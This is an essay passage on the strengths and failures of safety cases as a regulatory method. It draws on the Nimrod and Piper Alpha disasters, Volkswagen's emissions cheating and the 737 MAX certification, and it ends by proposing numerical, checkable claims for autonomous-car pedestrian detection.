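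The best-known example of a safety case going wrong is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the company had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had supported work that it should not have supported. An outside assessor is therefore not enough if that assessor shares the assumption.

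Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and clearer and calling them "risk cases". Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority after his review, and the authority's later audits found that the development and use of a robust safety case for military aircraft was "poorly defined and understood", especially when buying new equipment. This is evidence that organisations do safety cases badly even after a disaster has made the consequences clear, but not that another method would have worked better.

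The evidence in favour of safety cases is weaker. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore, and no disaster on that scale has happened in its waters since. But equipment, training and inspection changed too, and disasters this large were already rare.

Fixed tests don't remove the conflict of interest either. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the certification work for the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Both manufacturers had a great deal of control over the evidence, but Volkswagen couldn't choose the emissions limit. A company writing a safety case has more freedom, because it also proposes the acceptance criteria.

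An authority can require the developer to make numerical claims before the car goes on sale, then check them afterwards. Suppose the developer claims that the car's detector reports a pedestrian late in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. Twenty late reports in the first 5,000 encounters would refute that claim, since the claimed rate would produce about five. The authority could also require separate figures for wheelchair users and any other group it is concerned about. However, a camera detector can't report its own misses. The car would need another sensor to detect them, and any pedestrian that both missed would be absent from the developer's figures unless the car hit her or someone else reported the encounter.
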